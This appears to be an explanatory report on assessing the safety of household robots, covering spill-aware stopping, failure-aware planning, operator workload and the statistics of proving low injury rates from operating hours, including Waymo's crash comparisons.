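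A method that braked smoothly but ignored the water stopped the arm in 0.73 seconds. The water's surface tilted by 22.3°, enough to rise 16 mm up the side and spill. Hynninen and Kyrki's method treats the water as a small pendulum and plans the fastest stop that keeps the tilt below a chosen limit, here 5°. It stopped the arm in 0.87 seconds with a tilt of 5.3°. If the arm slowed at a steady rate in both cases, the gentler stop needed only about 3 cm more space.

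The method depends on knowing the container's shape and the depth of the liquid, which determine the length of the imaginary pendulum. The researchers therefore also tried lengths that were wrong by half.

| Stopping method | Stopping time | Greatest tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Water ignored | 0.73 s | 22.3° |
| Correct pendulum length | 0.87 s | 5.3° |
| Length 50% too short | 0.99 s | 1.8° |
| Length 50% too long | 0.86 s | 8.1° |

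Both errors still gave much less tilt than ignoring the water, which suggests that even a rough estimate of the load helps a lot. But in simulation, the overlong pendulum produced a tilt of only 5.5°, so the simulator understated the effect of that mistake. Hynninen and Kyrki also assume that the water is still when the stop begins, that the arm can move in any direction while slowing down, and that no direction is more dangerous than another. The last assumption may fail in a kitchen, where a child could be standing on one side of the arm.

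To use this method, a household robot would have to notice that it was carrying liquid and estimate how much. The safe way to stop depends on the task, and is different for a mug of coffee, a sleeping cat and an elderly person leaning on the robot's arm.

### Keeping people safe when the task fails

Tsai and colleagues propose a goal they call open-world safety, which means that a household robot should continue to meet its safety requirements in unfamiliar situations, even when it cannot do what it was asked to do. For example, if a chair blocks the hall, a robot carrying a hot drink can end the task safely by putting the drink down somewhere stable. They want tests to record unnecessary refusals separately, because a robot could also avoid burning anyone by refusing every difficult job.

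The requirement still applies when the task changes. If the owner calls the robot to another room while it is holding the drink, it has to put the drink somewhere safe before it starts the new job, because the drink is still hot.

They divide the problem into two conditions. *Protection validity* means the rules the robot is following still express the safety requirement, given its surroundings and what has happened earlier. *Protection viability* means the robot still has a justified way to obey those rules.

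Their example of the lamp and the pitcher shows how each condition can fail. A rule that only keeps the robot's arm away from the pitcher is no longer valid once the lamp's cord has caught on the pitcher's handle. If the robot notices the caught cord only after lifting the lamp, it may have the right rule but nowhere safe to put the lamp down. The conditions also affect each other, because correcting a rule may reveal that the planned escape was never safe.

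For validity, Tsai and colleagues suggest that the robot look again from another angle when an uncertain fact could change which action is safe, and that it keep a restriction until it has evidence that the danger has gone. A record that the robot started to rinse a cloth, for example, is not evidence that the cloth is clean. For viability, they suggest faster reactions, earlier prediction of trouble, and a low-level filter that does not have to wait for a slow vision-language model.

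They also describe an experiment that would test viability directly. A robot would carry water towards a padded moving obstacle while testers varied the load, the floor's grip and the space available. The testers would first measure the last moment the robot could stop safely, then check whether it acted before that moment.

The argument is persuasive, but it describes a target rather than a working system. It depends on the robot having enough information, time and control to act safely, and on no other part of its software being able to bypass the protection. The first condition is often in doubt when the situation is unfamiliar.

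Viability seems easier to extend to new tasks than validity. A developer can calculate stopping distances for a range of loads without knowing which job the robot will do, but no calculation can show whether a rule fails to account for a hazard such as a cord.

### Planning for failures that nobody can prevent

In *Failing Gracefully*, Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026) assume that some gripper failures are unavoidable and undetectable, and ask how a robot should move so that they do as little harm as possible. For instance, a robot carrying a bottle of hot water past somebody in a hallway could hold it on the side of its body away from that person.

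For each possible position, their method multiplies the chance that a failure would affect a nearby person or object by the severity of the result. It adds these figures up along the route and combines them with the cost of moving:

total cost = motion cost + w × expected harm

The weight w determines how much extra movement is acceptable to reduce the harm. The method can be used without knowing why the robot might fail, which makes it attractive for unforeseen failures.

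The researchers built a simulator, FailBench, that can disable joints, sensors and grippers, but they tested their method only on dropped objects. A simulated arm followed each of four routes across a table 60 times, with a 25% chance of dropping its load on each run. Fragile objects had a severity of 10 and ordinary ones 2. The planner used a weight of 1.

| Route | Motion cost | Predicted harm | Total cost | Harm in simulation |
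|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 1.914 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 1.710 | 5.60 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 1.722 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 2.194 | 0.27 |

The method correctly identified the least and most harmful routes, but it ranked route 1 as safer than route 3, even though route 1 caused about eight times as much harm. Some of that difference may be due to chance, as there were only about 15 drops per route.

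The choice of weight matters just as much. Route 2 had the lowest total cost, so a planner using these figures would have picked the most damaging route. Raising the weight from 1 to 1.2 would have switched the choice to route 3, which was only slightly longer and did 93% less harm. Somebody has to choose the weight and also decide how to compare different kinds of harm, such as broken vases and a burned hand.

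*Failing Gracefully* also assumes that the robot knows what every nearby object is and how easily it could be damaged, which is a hard requirement to meet in an unfamiliar room. The robot could instead carry everything low, keep it over the floor or a worktop, and never pass it above a person. This cruder policy would capture some of the benefit, and the robot could follow it without knowing what it was holding or how fragile nearby objects were.

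### Asking a person for help

When a robot cannot determine what to do, it can call a remote operator, who can see that a cord has caught on a pitcher or check with the owner whether an unlabelled bottle contains bleach. Operators can judge situations that no developer foresaw, but the number of calls can become very large.

Suppose a company has 10,000 robots that each do 40 tasks a day, and 5% of tasks produce a false alarm that takes an operator 2 minutes to deal with. Operators would spend about 670 hours a day on 20,000 false alarms, which would require 83 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. At the 35% false-alarm rate of FIPER's preferred version, the company would need more than 580 people.

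Calls will also bunch together. If half of them come during four hours in the evening, about 83 operators will be busy at any moment in that period, and the company will need more than that if it wants robots to get quick answers. Over a year, each robot's false alarms will take up about 24 hours of paid operator time.

The work would also be monotonous. At the hazard and detection rates in the earlier monitor example, an operator who takes 240 calls in a shift will see about four real hazards, and could easily approve one of them by habit.

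The robot could reduce the load on its human helpers by first looking from another angle, as Tsai and colleagues suggest, and calling only if the answer would change what it did. It could also ask before starting a task, because a robot with empty hands can wait ten minutes for a reply at no risk to anyone, while one holding a slipping pan needs to act within a second. Human help is therefore a good way to decide whether a task is safe to begin, but a poor substitute for a backup controller once the task is under way.

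### How much coverage these protections can replace

Limits on force and speed can replace a great deal of scenario testing for collisions. A manufacturer who measured both kinds of contact for 29 body regions, with the arm in 20 poses, would take 1,160 measurements. That number would not grow if the robot learned new chores, because the tests have to cover what the arm can physically do, which is a much smaller set than what an owner can ask for.

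However, the results apply only to the robot as tested. If the gripper is holding a knife or a 15 kg box, the measurements no longer describe what would hit somebody. The manufacturer then has to restrict what the robot picks up or show that it recognises sharp and heavy objects, which raises the problem of unfamiliar homes again.

General protections against spills, burns and poisonings reduce the coverage problem but do not remove it. A filter that prevents hot liquid from passing over people can apply to every task that involves a hot drink, so testers no longer have to examine each task separately. They still have to test whether the filter recognises hot liquid in a teapot, a baby's bottle and an unmarked flask, in unfamiliar kitchens. CORE's failures suggest that most of the testing should focus on this recognition.

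Rules about the robot's own actions can make some hazards manageable. For example, the robot could switch off any appliance it had turned on before leaving the room, and refuse to pour anything into a container that was not empty. The first rule would prevent some fires without interfering with a resident's cooking, and the second would prevent some of the accidents with bleach. However, the rules would also make the robot worse at cooking a stew, and neither would make it remove a blanket from a heater.

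For a light wheeled robot that carries laundry and never handles knives or hot liquids, much of the safety case could rest on showing that the harm it can do is bounded. That argument could not support as much of the case for a 65 kg humanoid that cooks, because the humanoid's most serious hazards are falling, for which nobody has established safe contact limits, and misidentifying objects.

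## How many operating hours support a safety claim

A manufacturer can also put robots to work and count the injuries they cause. This gives an injury rate, or at least an upper limit on it, without listing every situation the robots might face. But showing that serious injuries are rare requires a very long operating record.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose a fleet causes serious injuries at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and each injury is independent of the others. (In practice, the rate may vary across homes and software updates.) The probability of no serious injury in T hours is then e^(−λT). At one serious injury per million hours, a fleet has a 37% chance of completing a million hours without one, so an injury-free million hours is weak evidence that the true rate is lower.

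Statisticians set an upper limit on the failure rate λ by finding the rate at which a clean record over T hours would be implausible. If "implausible" means a 5% chance, the limit is the rate that makes e^(−λT) equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives λT = ln 20 ≈ 2.996, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is very close to 3/T.

If 10,000 robots each work four hours a day, the fleet logs 40,000 hours daily. After 75 days it has 3 million hours, and if no robot has seriously hurt anyone, the upper limit on the serious injury rate is one per million hours. Lowering the limit to one per ten million hours takes 750 days without a serious injury.

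At one serious injury per million hours, a robot working 1,460 hours a year would cause one about every 700 years, and the whole fleet would cause about 15 a year.

A record with a few injuries can still support a safety claim, but it must cover more hours. With k injuries, the upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer injuries would occur only 5% of the time. The multiplier in the table replaces the 3 in 3/T.

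| Injuries so far | Multiplier | Days to support one per million hours | Days to support one per ten million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 75 | 750 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 119 | 1,186 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 157 | 1,574 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 194 | 1,938 |
| 10 | 16.96 | 424 | 4,241 |

A robot has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of quickly supporting a claim that it meets the limit. If the true rate is one event per two million hours, the fleet has a 22% chance of getting through its first 75 days without an event. At one event per ten million hours, the chance is 74%.

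The manufacturer also has to decide in advance when counting starts and stops. A fleet whose true rate is one injury per million hours has a 5% chance of getting through its first 75 days without one. If the manufacturer restarts the count after each injury, the same fleet will achieve a clean 75-day stretch after about 16 months on average, so advertising that stretch alone would be misleading.

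Laboratory trials are far too short to support a safety claim. If a robot succeeds at 20 tasks out of 20, its failure rate could still be as high as 14%, because a robot that succeeds 86% of the time has about a 5% chance of 20 successes in a row (0.86²⁰). If the researchers also saw no injuries, the injury rate could likewise be as high as 14% per task.

### Why engineers gave up on testing for very low rates

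In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight system with a required failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies day and night would still take about 114 years to produce the first failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

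A possible shortcut is to track how quickly a program improves as programmers fix its bugs, then extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a program that had six bugs removed. The fitted curve implied that reaching the required reliability would take 23 bug fixes, and that finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Testers meet the frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and removing it improves the program less. In one control system, nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time to the next failure less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.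 A household robot with many rare hazards could show the same slowing improvement.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculate what a failure-free record implies for someone with no prior opinion about the system. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of a further t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t), so the chance of repeating the failure-free period is one half. A robot fleet with 75 failure-free days behind it has an even chance of another 75 and a 9% chance of another 750. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires having already observed a billion, or having some other strong reason for confidence.

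Household robots probably don't need to meet the standard for flight software. Butler and Finelli use "ultrareliability" for failure rates below one per ten million hours, and a robot that seriously injured somebody once per million hours would fall in their "moderate" range. A large fleet can log the 3 million hours needed to support a claim of that rate within months, but if the true rate is one per million, the robots will seriously injure about three people in that time.

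*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a company would have to drive its cars 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

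That best case assumes no deaths. If the cars killed people at the human rate and the company wanted to estimate that rate to within 20%, it would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Injuries are easier to study because they are more common. Police reports gave 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would support a claim that the cars' rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show their cars were safe by test-driving alone before selling them, and called for other methods and for regulations that adapt as evidence arrives.

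### Counting what the developer already knows

The 3/T limit uses only the operating record. A manufacturer may also have good evidence from before release, such as proofs about a simple braking system or thousands of simulated runs. Bayesian statistics can include this evidence as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates before operation begins. But nobody can justify the whole distribution, and when failures are rare, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on its shape.

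Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference to get round this. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is below this target". Many distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

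In this example, the claim to support is that the car's death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Before road testing, the assessor is 90% confident that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. The least favourable assumption is that a car that meets this target only just meets it, and that a car that misses it is only just worse than a human driver. Assuming a much more dangerous car would be more favourable, because it would soon cause a death and the danger would be discovered.

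The odds in favour of the safer car therefore start at 9 to 1. After 69 million miles without a death, they change as follows:

- The safer car had a 99% chance of a record this clean.
- The car at the human rate had a 47% chance.
- The odds rise to 9 × 0.99/0.47, or about 19 to 1, which is 95% confidence.

So the assessor needs 69 million miles instead of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence in the target needs 476 million. (The two kinds of 95% differ in meaning. In the RAND calculation, a car worse than the limit would have less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. Here, the assessor gives a 95% probability that the car is better than the limit.)

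The operating time needed for the hypothetical robot fleet also varies widely with the assessor's prior confidence. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the robot causes at most one serious injury per 100 million hours needs 19 days without a serious injury to support a claim of at most one per million hours. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs 130 days, compared with 75 under the simple rule.

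This is a sensible way to combine evidence, but the starting confidence is itself in dispute for a general-purpose robot. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulation or on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. A force limit on a light wheeled robot might justify 90% confidence about crushing injuries. The same confidence about poisonings and fires would be hard to justify, because the tests and monitors that might supply it have the gaps that made operating evidence necessary. The method also cannot support a claim stronger than the assessor's initial target, regardless of the number of failure-free miles.

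The log's level of detail matters too. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a driving monitor that can fail either by intervening when it shouldn't or by missing a danger. If the log records only that a failure happened, not which kind, an assessor can be far too confident, even when trying to use the data cautiously. A robot log that recorded both a towel left on the floor and a spilled kettle as "task failed" would have a similar defect.

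Interventions also make operating hours harder to interpret. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after a car brakes does not show that it needed to brake, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't braked. The same applies when a remote operator takes over a household robot, so supervised hours are weak evidence of how safe the robot is without an operator unless someone works out which interventions prevented an injury.

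Salako and Muhammad also describe work by Bishop and colleagues on staged deployment, in which a company starts with a small fleet and expands it as clean hours accumulate. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a rough idea of how slowly a cautious company would expand. With 3 million clean hours and no prior opinion, there is a 90% chance that the next 333,000 hours will be clean, which is about eight days for the fleet of 10,000.

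### What driverless taxis have shown

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. It drove them as a taxi service, so the public shared the risk while Waymo gathered the evidence. Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside an estimate of human drivers' crash rates over the same distance in the same areas.

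| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

In total, Waymo had 841 fewer injury crashes than the human rate predicts. These counts include crashes that somebody else caused.

The result depends on the comparison group. Waymo's researchers describe their method in a series of journal papers, most recently in 2025. They start with police crash records and state mileage data for the counties where Waymo operates, and keep only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use, excluding freeways. Then they give more weight to the parts of each city where the taxis drive most. Location matters a great deal, since the human injury-crash rate is 6.71 per million miles in the San Francisco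 comparison and 1.95 in Phoenix.

Comparisons with human drivers also have to correct for crashes that people never report. Waymo must report every crash with an alleged injury to NHTSA, but the agency estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. The correction makes the reduction larger, but without it the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would still be 74%.

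The comparison group includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, because the aim is to measure the effect on roads as they are. Waymo says a comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be useful, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive. The current comparison also does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

Some outside evidence supports the claim that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. IIHS, a US road-safety institute funded by insurers, counted 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, including only those serious enough to report to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*). Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) puts the overall reduction at 68%, but notes that Waymo did worse than human drivers in Austin. The reinsurer Swiss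 Re worked with Waymo to compare insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo's bodily-injury claims were 92% lower than those of the general driving population and 90% lower than those of people driving the latest cars.

Early estimates have also been close to later ones. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that Waymo's comparison at 7.1 million miles found an 80% lower injury-crash rate. After 38 times as many miles, in more cities, the figure is 82%.

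There is less evidence about the worst outcomes, as analysts have pointed out (Quartz, 2026). The published rates imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. By the earlier table, 3 events are compatible with an average as high as 7.75. That would still be 87% below the human figure, but the category combines injuries such as broken legs with deaths, so it cannot give a separate death rate.

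An average can also hide uneven performance. Waymo's injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections were 96% below the human figure, but front-to-rear injury crashes were only 48% below it and made up nearly half of Waymo's total.

The crash comparison is strong evidence that Waymo's taxis reduce injuries on the surface streets where they operate, and it did not require a list of every situation on those streets. Waymo uses its safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, and uses the crash record only afterward to check whether that process worked.

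### What to count for a robot

A household version of Waymo's comparison would need a unit of exposure, a baseline injury rate for humans and reliable injury reports, all of which are harder to get for housework than for driving.

Somebody has to decide which hours count towards a safety claim. Each robot in the invented fleet operates for 4 hours a day and stands in a cupboard for the other 20. The fleet takes 75 days to reach 3 million operating hours. If the cupboard hours also counted, it would reach 3 million in 12.5 days, and the claim would sound six times as strong on the same evidence.

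Even when only working hours are counted, results per hour can lead to a different conclusion from results per task. *Habilis-β* (2026), a report from Tommoro Robotics, compares the company's robot model with π0.5 in one-hour runs of a warehouse job. It counts an intervention whenever the robot runs out of time on a task or an operator stops it. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published figures.

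| Measure | Habilis-β | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed per hour | 124 | 19 |
| Average time between interventions | 137 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Interventions per hour | 26 | 78 |
| Interventions per completed task | 0.21 | 4.1 |

Habilis-β needed help a third as often per hour, but about a nineteenth as often per completed task. Injury rates would also depend on whether they were measured per hour or per task, although these interventions were not injuries and many were timeouts. If two robots caused the same number of accidents per bath cleaned, one that took three hours per bath would look safer per hour than one that took 20 minutes.

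Tasks of a stated kind are probably the best unit for comparing a robot with a person, because the owner wants a clean bath however long it takes. Encounters with people might be a better unit for collisions, since hours without a collision in an empty house are poor evidence about a crowded kitchen. Fires could start while the robot is idle, so calendar time in the home matters for them too. A manufacturer could publish all of these figures, split by type of chore, and let others choose the denominator.

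The amount of evidence needed depends on how often people cause serious injuries doing the same work. If people doing housework seriously hurt somebody once per 100,000 hours, the hypothetical fleet could support a claim to be no worse after 7.5 days without a serious injury. If the rate is once per ten million hours, it would need 750 days. To measure the human rate, researchers would need the number of injuries from each chore and the time people spend on it. Waymo's difficulty with sober drivers shows that the exposure data can be what is missing.

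They would also have to decide whose injuries to count. A robot that takes over the cooking removes the risk that the cook burns their own hand, but it may endanger a toddler who was never at risk from the cook. Waymo counts anybody injured in a crash, inside or outside its car, and also publishes separate figures for pedestrians and cyclists. Separate figures for children and for people who did not choose to own the robot would show whether a lower total came from shifting harm onto them.

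Missing reports weaken the limit proportionally. If only a third of serious injuries are reported to the manufacturer, 3 million hours with no reports support a limit of three serious injuries per million hours rather than one. A car's sensors usually detect a crash, but a robot may not detect that food it served made somebody ill or that a blanket it moved caught fire an hour later. Product-safety law can require a manufacturer to report a serious accident it hears about, but accidents that nobody connects with the robot will still go unreported.

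Crash and injury reports are also of limited use without mileage or operating hours. NHTSA's reporting order covers every company that operates driverless cars in the US, but IIHS could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available. If a rule made robot manufacturers report injuries but let them keep their operating hours private, regulators could not calculate injury rates for the manufacturers that did so.

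### What robot makers disclosed in 2026

Published figures from the robot industry mostly concern orders, production and installations. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025 but that the number working is in the low thousands, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). Buyers wanted most of the rest for entertainment. Zhou's installation estimate is well above the International Federation of Robotics' figure of about 7,000 sales, which covers only full-size humanoids.

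Agility Robotics has had to disclose more than most because it listed on the US stock market in November 2026. Its filing shows commitments for nine facilities and a $300 million order from a single related party for 1,000 robots to ship in 2027. It had three robots at its flagship customer. Nexithon Technologies concludes that the order book is real but "the deployed hours are not yet".

Other announcements are about output or ability. Tesla has begun making production-quality units of its Optimus humanoid in Fremont, California, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). Figure reports that its humanoids completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, according to Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026). Neither announcement includes operating hours or an injury count, so nobody can calculate a harm rate from them.

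Some fleets are so small that even a year without injuries would support only a weak safety claim. If Agility's three robots at that customer ran day and night for a year without hurting anyone, they would log 26,280 hours, and the upper limit on the rate of serious injury would be one per 8,760 hours, or one per robot per year of continuous work. Two thousand robots working four hours a day could support a limit of one per million hours after 375 days without an injury, provided they were the same model doing the same kind of work. The few thousand humanoids now working come from many manufacturers and do different jobs, so a rate calculated from their combined hours would not describe any of them.

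## Whether operating hours carry over to new homes, tasks and software

An injury rate measured last year predicts next year's injuries only if the robot keeps encountering the same mix of situations and responding to them in the same way. Most manufacturers will want to sell to different households, add new chores and update the software, and any of these can change the situations or the responses.

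### New kinds of household

Suppose a robot seriously injures someone once per 10 million hours (10⁻⁷ an hour) in most homes, but once per 100,000 hours (10⁻⁵) in homes with toddlers. Few of the first buyers have small children, so toddler homes account for 5% of use. The average rate for the fleet is

0.95 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.05 × 10⁻⁵ = 5.95 × 10⁻⁷

or about 0.6 injuries per million hours. Then the price falls, more families buy the robot, and toddler homes rise to 30% of use:

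0.70 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.30 × 10⁻⁵ = 30.7 × 10⁻⁷

The rate is now about 3.1 serious injuries per million hours, roughly five times the earlier rate. In a fleet of 10,000 robots working four hours a day, serious injuries would rise from about 9 a year to about 45, with no change to the robots.

Serious injuries could become much more common under the new mix even if the fleet had a clean record under the old one. If the fleet completed 3 million hours without a serious injury, the usual upper limit on the rate would be one per million hours. But only 150,000 of those hours were in homes with toddlers, so the record is compatible with a robot that is harmless elsewhere and seriously injures someone once per 50,000 hours around toddlers. Under the new mix, that robot would cause six serious injuries per million hours.

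*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) gives a general formula in which a system's failure probability is the sum, over all types of demand, of each type's share of use multiplied by the failure probability for that type. A declared domain is therefore not enough to interpret an operating record, because it can permit homes with toddlers without specifying whether they make up 5% or 30% of use.

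The manufacturer can deal with this by reporting hours and injuries separately for each type of home, but each type then has a much smaller sample. At 5% of use, toddler homes supply 2,000 of the fleet's 40,000 daily hours, so showing a limit of one injury per million hours in those homes takes 1,500 injury-free days, instead of 75 for the whole fleet. Finer divisions shrink the samples further. Four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the home has stairs or a dog, create 16 types. If they are equally common, 3 million injury-free hours support a limit of only one injury per 62,500 hours for each type. For 95% confidence that all 16 limits hold at once, the limit loosens to about one injury per 32,500 hours.

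It makes sense to separate only the homes where there is reason to expect a large difference. The manufacturer could also recruit more of these homes. If 30% of the homes had toddlers, the 1,500 days would fall to 250, but six times as many toddlers would be living with a robot that nobody had shown to be safe around them.

HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report for Britain's Department for Transport, recommends approving automated vehicles separately for each place of use. It distinguishes the ODD, which describes what the designers intended, from the "target operating domain", where the vehicle will really run. Under this approach, a vehicle tested only in Greenwich and Coventry could not get approval for a route in Milton Keynes. Nobody could inspect every customer's home, but a robot manufacturer could state which kinds of household its operating record covers.

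### New tasks and a long supply of surprises

Suppose the fleet has spent its 3 million hours doing laundry and tidying, and an update enables it to cook. The manufacturer can still advertise 3 million hours, but none of them involved cooking. If owners use the robots to cook for 10% of their working time, the fleet will need 750 days without a cooking injury to support a limit of one injury per million cooking hours. Some of the old record may also lose value as evidence, because a robot may now be tidying while a pan heats on the hob.

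The way people use a robot can also change without a software update. An owner who trusts the robot with towels may start asking it to dry the dog. A missing-mass estimate from the old log would not account for this change, because it relies on new requests following the old usage profile.

Even if a robot's use stays the same, fixing each problem as it appears may not make it much safer. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, illustrates this with two imaginary vehicles. Both drive a billion test miles and meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles on average. The table uses figures from Koopman (2018), with the last row calculated from them.

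| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | Once per 100 million miles | Once per 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen in testing | All, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after fixing every kind seen | With luck, no surprises left | 1.01 million |
| Surprises in testing that were one of a kind | Almost none | About 990 of 1,000 |

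The second vehicle's surprises have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which events too rare to turn up individually in testing make up much of the total. Its developer could fix 1,000 problems perfectly and improve the car by only 1%. Based on the last row, counting how often the same kind of surprise comes back may distinguish the two cases.

The heavy tail of surprises is a strong argument against promising that a robot will soon be safe because engineers are fixing whatever goes wrong. It is a weaker reason to doubt a fleet's existing record. If use and software stay the same, new surprises keep occurring at the same average rate, and the record measures that rate whether or not the next one has been seen before. The heavy tail matters most when a manufacturer wants to discount an injury on the grounds that its cause has been removed.

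Surprises also become more numerous as a fleet grows. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* attributes the growing concern about robotaxis to more vehicles driving more miles in more cities. Many of the difficult cases combine ordinary things. For example, if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, a car should stop, wait for the pedestrian to let go and cross, and then drive on. If a road worker is holding the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it to "slow". Ordinary household objects can also combine in difficult ways, as when a lamp cord catches on a pitcher, so a heavy tail is plausible for housework, although nobody has yet published enough household operating data to measure it.

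### New software

A "proven in use" argument relies on a long record of safe operation. According to Salako and colleagues, IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, requires that record to come from an identical system under identical conditions of use. They find this too harsh because a small change only occasionally ruins a system's reliability, so the old record is still relevant after the change, though less so.

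A retrained neural network is a difficult case even under a more relaxed rule. When a programmer edits the code that sets the gripper's maximum force, reviewers can trace which other functions depend on it. Retraining can change weights throughout the network, so examples meant to improve cooking might also change how the robot carries a laundry basket, and reviewers can't detect this by reading the new weights.

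The retraining may not even fix the problem it was meant to fix. Koopman cites a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He tentatively suggests that when one network handles everything from camera image to steering, it is hard to work out which new data would correct an unwanted behavior. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, likewise warn that successive repairs to a machine-learning system might make its failure probability go up and down with no clear improvement.

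Koopman (2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*), in a mailing-list reply about the RAND mileage calculation, lists software updates, possibly weekly, first among the reasons to doubt such calculations. If every version of the robot's software started its record from zero, weekly updates would give each version 280,000 hours. Even with no injuries, that would support an upper limit of only one injury per 93,000 hours. Supporting a limit of one per million hours would take 75 days without an update, and the robots would run all that time with every fault their developer already knew how to fix.

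### When an old record still counts

Operating hours from an earlier version or setting can support a claim about a new one if there is good reason to believe the change made things no worse. Salako and colleagues describe several kinds of reason, which this table adapts to household robots, with examples and doubts.

| Reason to expect no increase in harm | Robot example | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
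| Engineers removed a known fault | A patch stops the gripper opening when the robot restarts | The patch may introduce another fault |
| Engineers added an independent safeguard | A separate circuit stops the arm if it pushes too hard | Stopping may itself cause harm |
| Better methods produced the new version | The new model trained in more varied homes | This model may be an unlucky exception |
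| The new conditions are easier | The robot moves from homes with toddlers to homes without | The new homes may be harder in another way |

The best argument for carrying operating hours over to new software is normally that the update adds a safeguard. If the safeguard can only prevent accidents, the new version will fail only in situations where the old one also failed. But a safeguard that abruptly stops a robot carrying hot soup can cause an accident that the old version would have avoided.

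According to Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, current practice tends to count an old operating record in full or discard it. They use conservative Bayesian inference to give it partial credit. In their example, a driverless car has operated through a winter and is about to operate in the same city in summer, when difficult conditions make up 9% of scenarios instead of 14%. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be 84.4% confident that the car fails in at most one in 1,000 summer scenarios. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%, and further winter driving barely helps. They estimate that the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones.

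So old evidence still counts, but for much less, when the change is probably for the better. Their example keeps the software fixed, leaving updates to future work, and moves from harder conditions to easier ones. A cautious robot manufacturer would start with simple chores in homes without children and add the difficult cases later. It could not use the "no worse" argument at any step, because everyone would expect the new conditions to be worse.

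A small doubt about whether an argument is correct can also outweigh a very good record. Strigini (2025) gives the example of a safety analysis that puts the probability of a mishap at 10⁻⁷ per mission. If there is a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and the true figure is 10⁻², the probability to act on is

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

which is 10,000 times the original figure. Strigini suggests looking for a weaker backup claim that would hold even if the main one failed. A backup claim of 10⁻⁴ would bring the total down to about 10⁻⁵. For a retrained laundry robot, weak motors could supply this kind of backup. However badly the new network behaves, the arm cannot push harder than the motors allow. A cooking robot has no equivalent protection against serving undercooked chicken.

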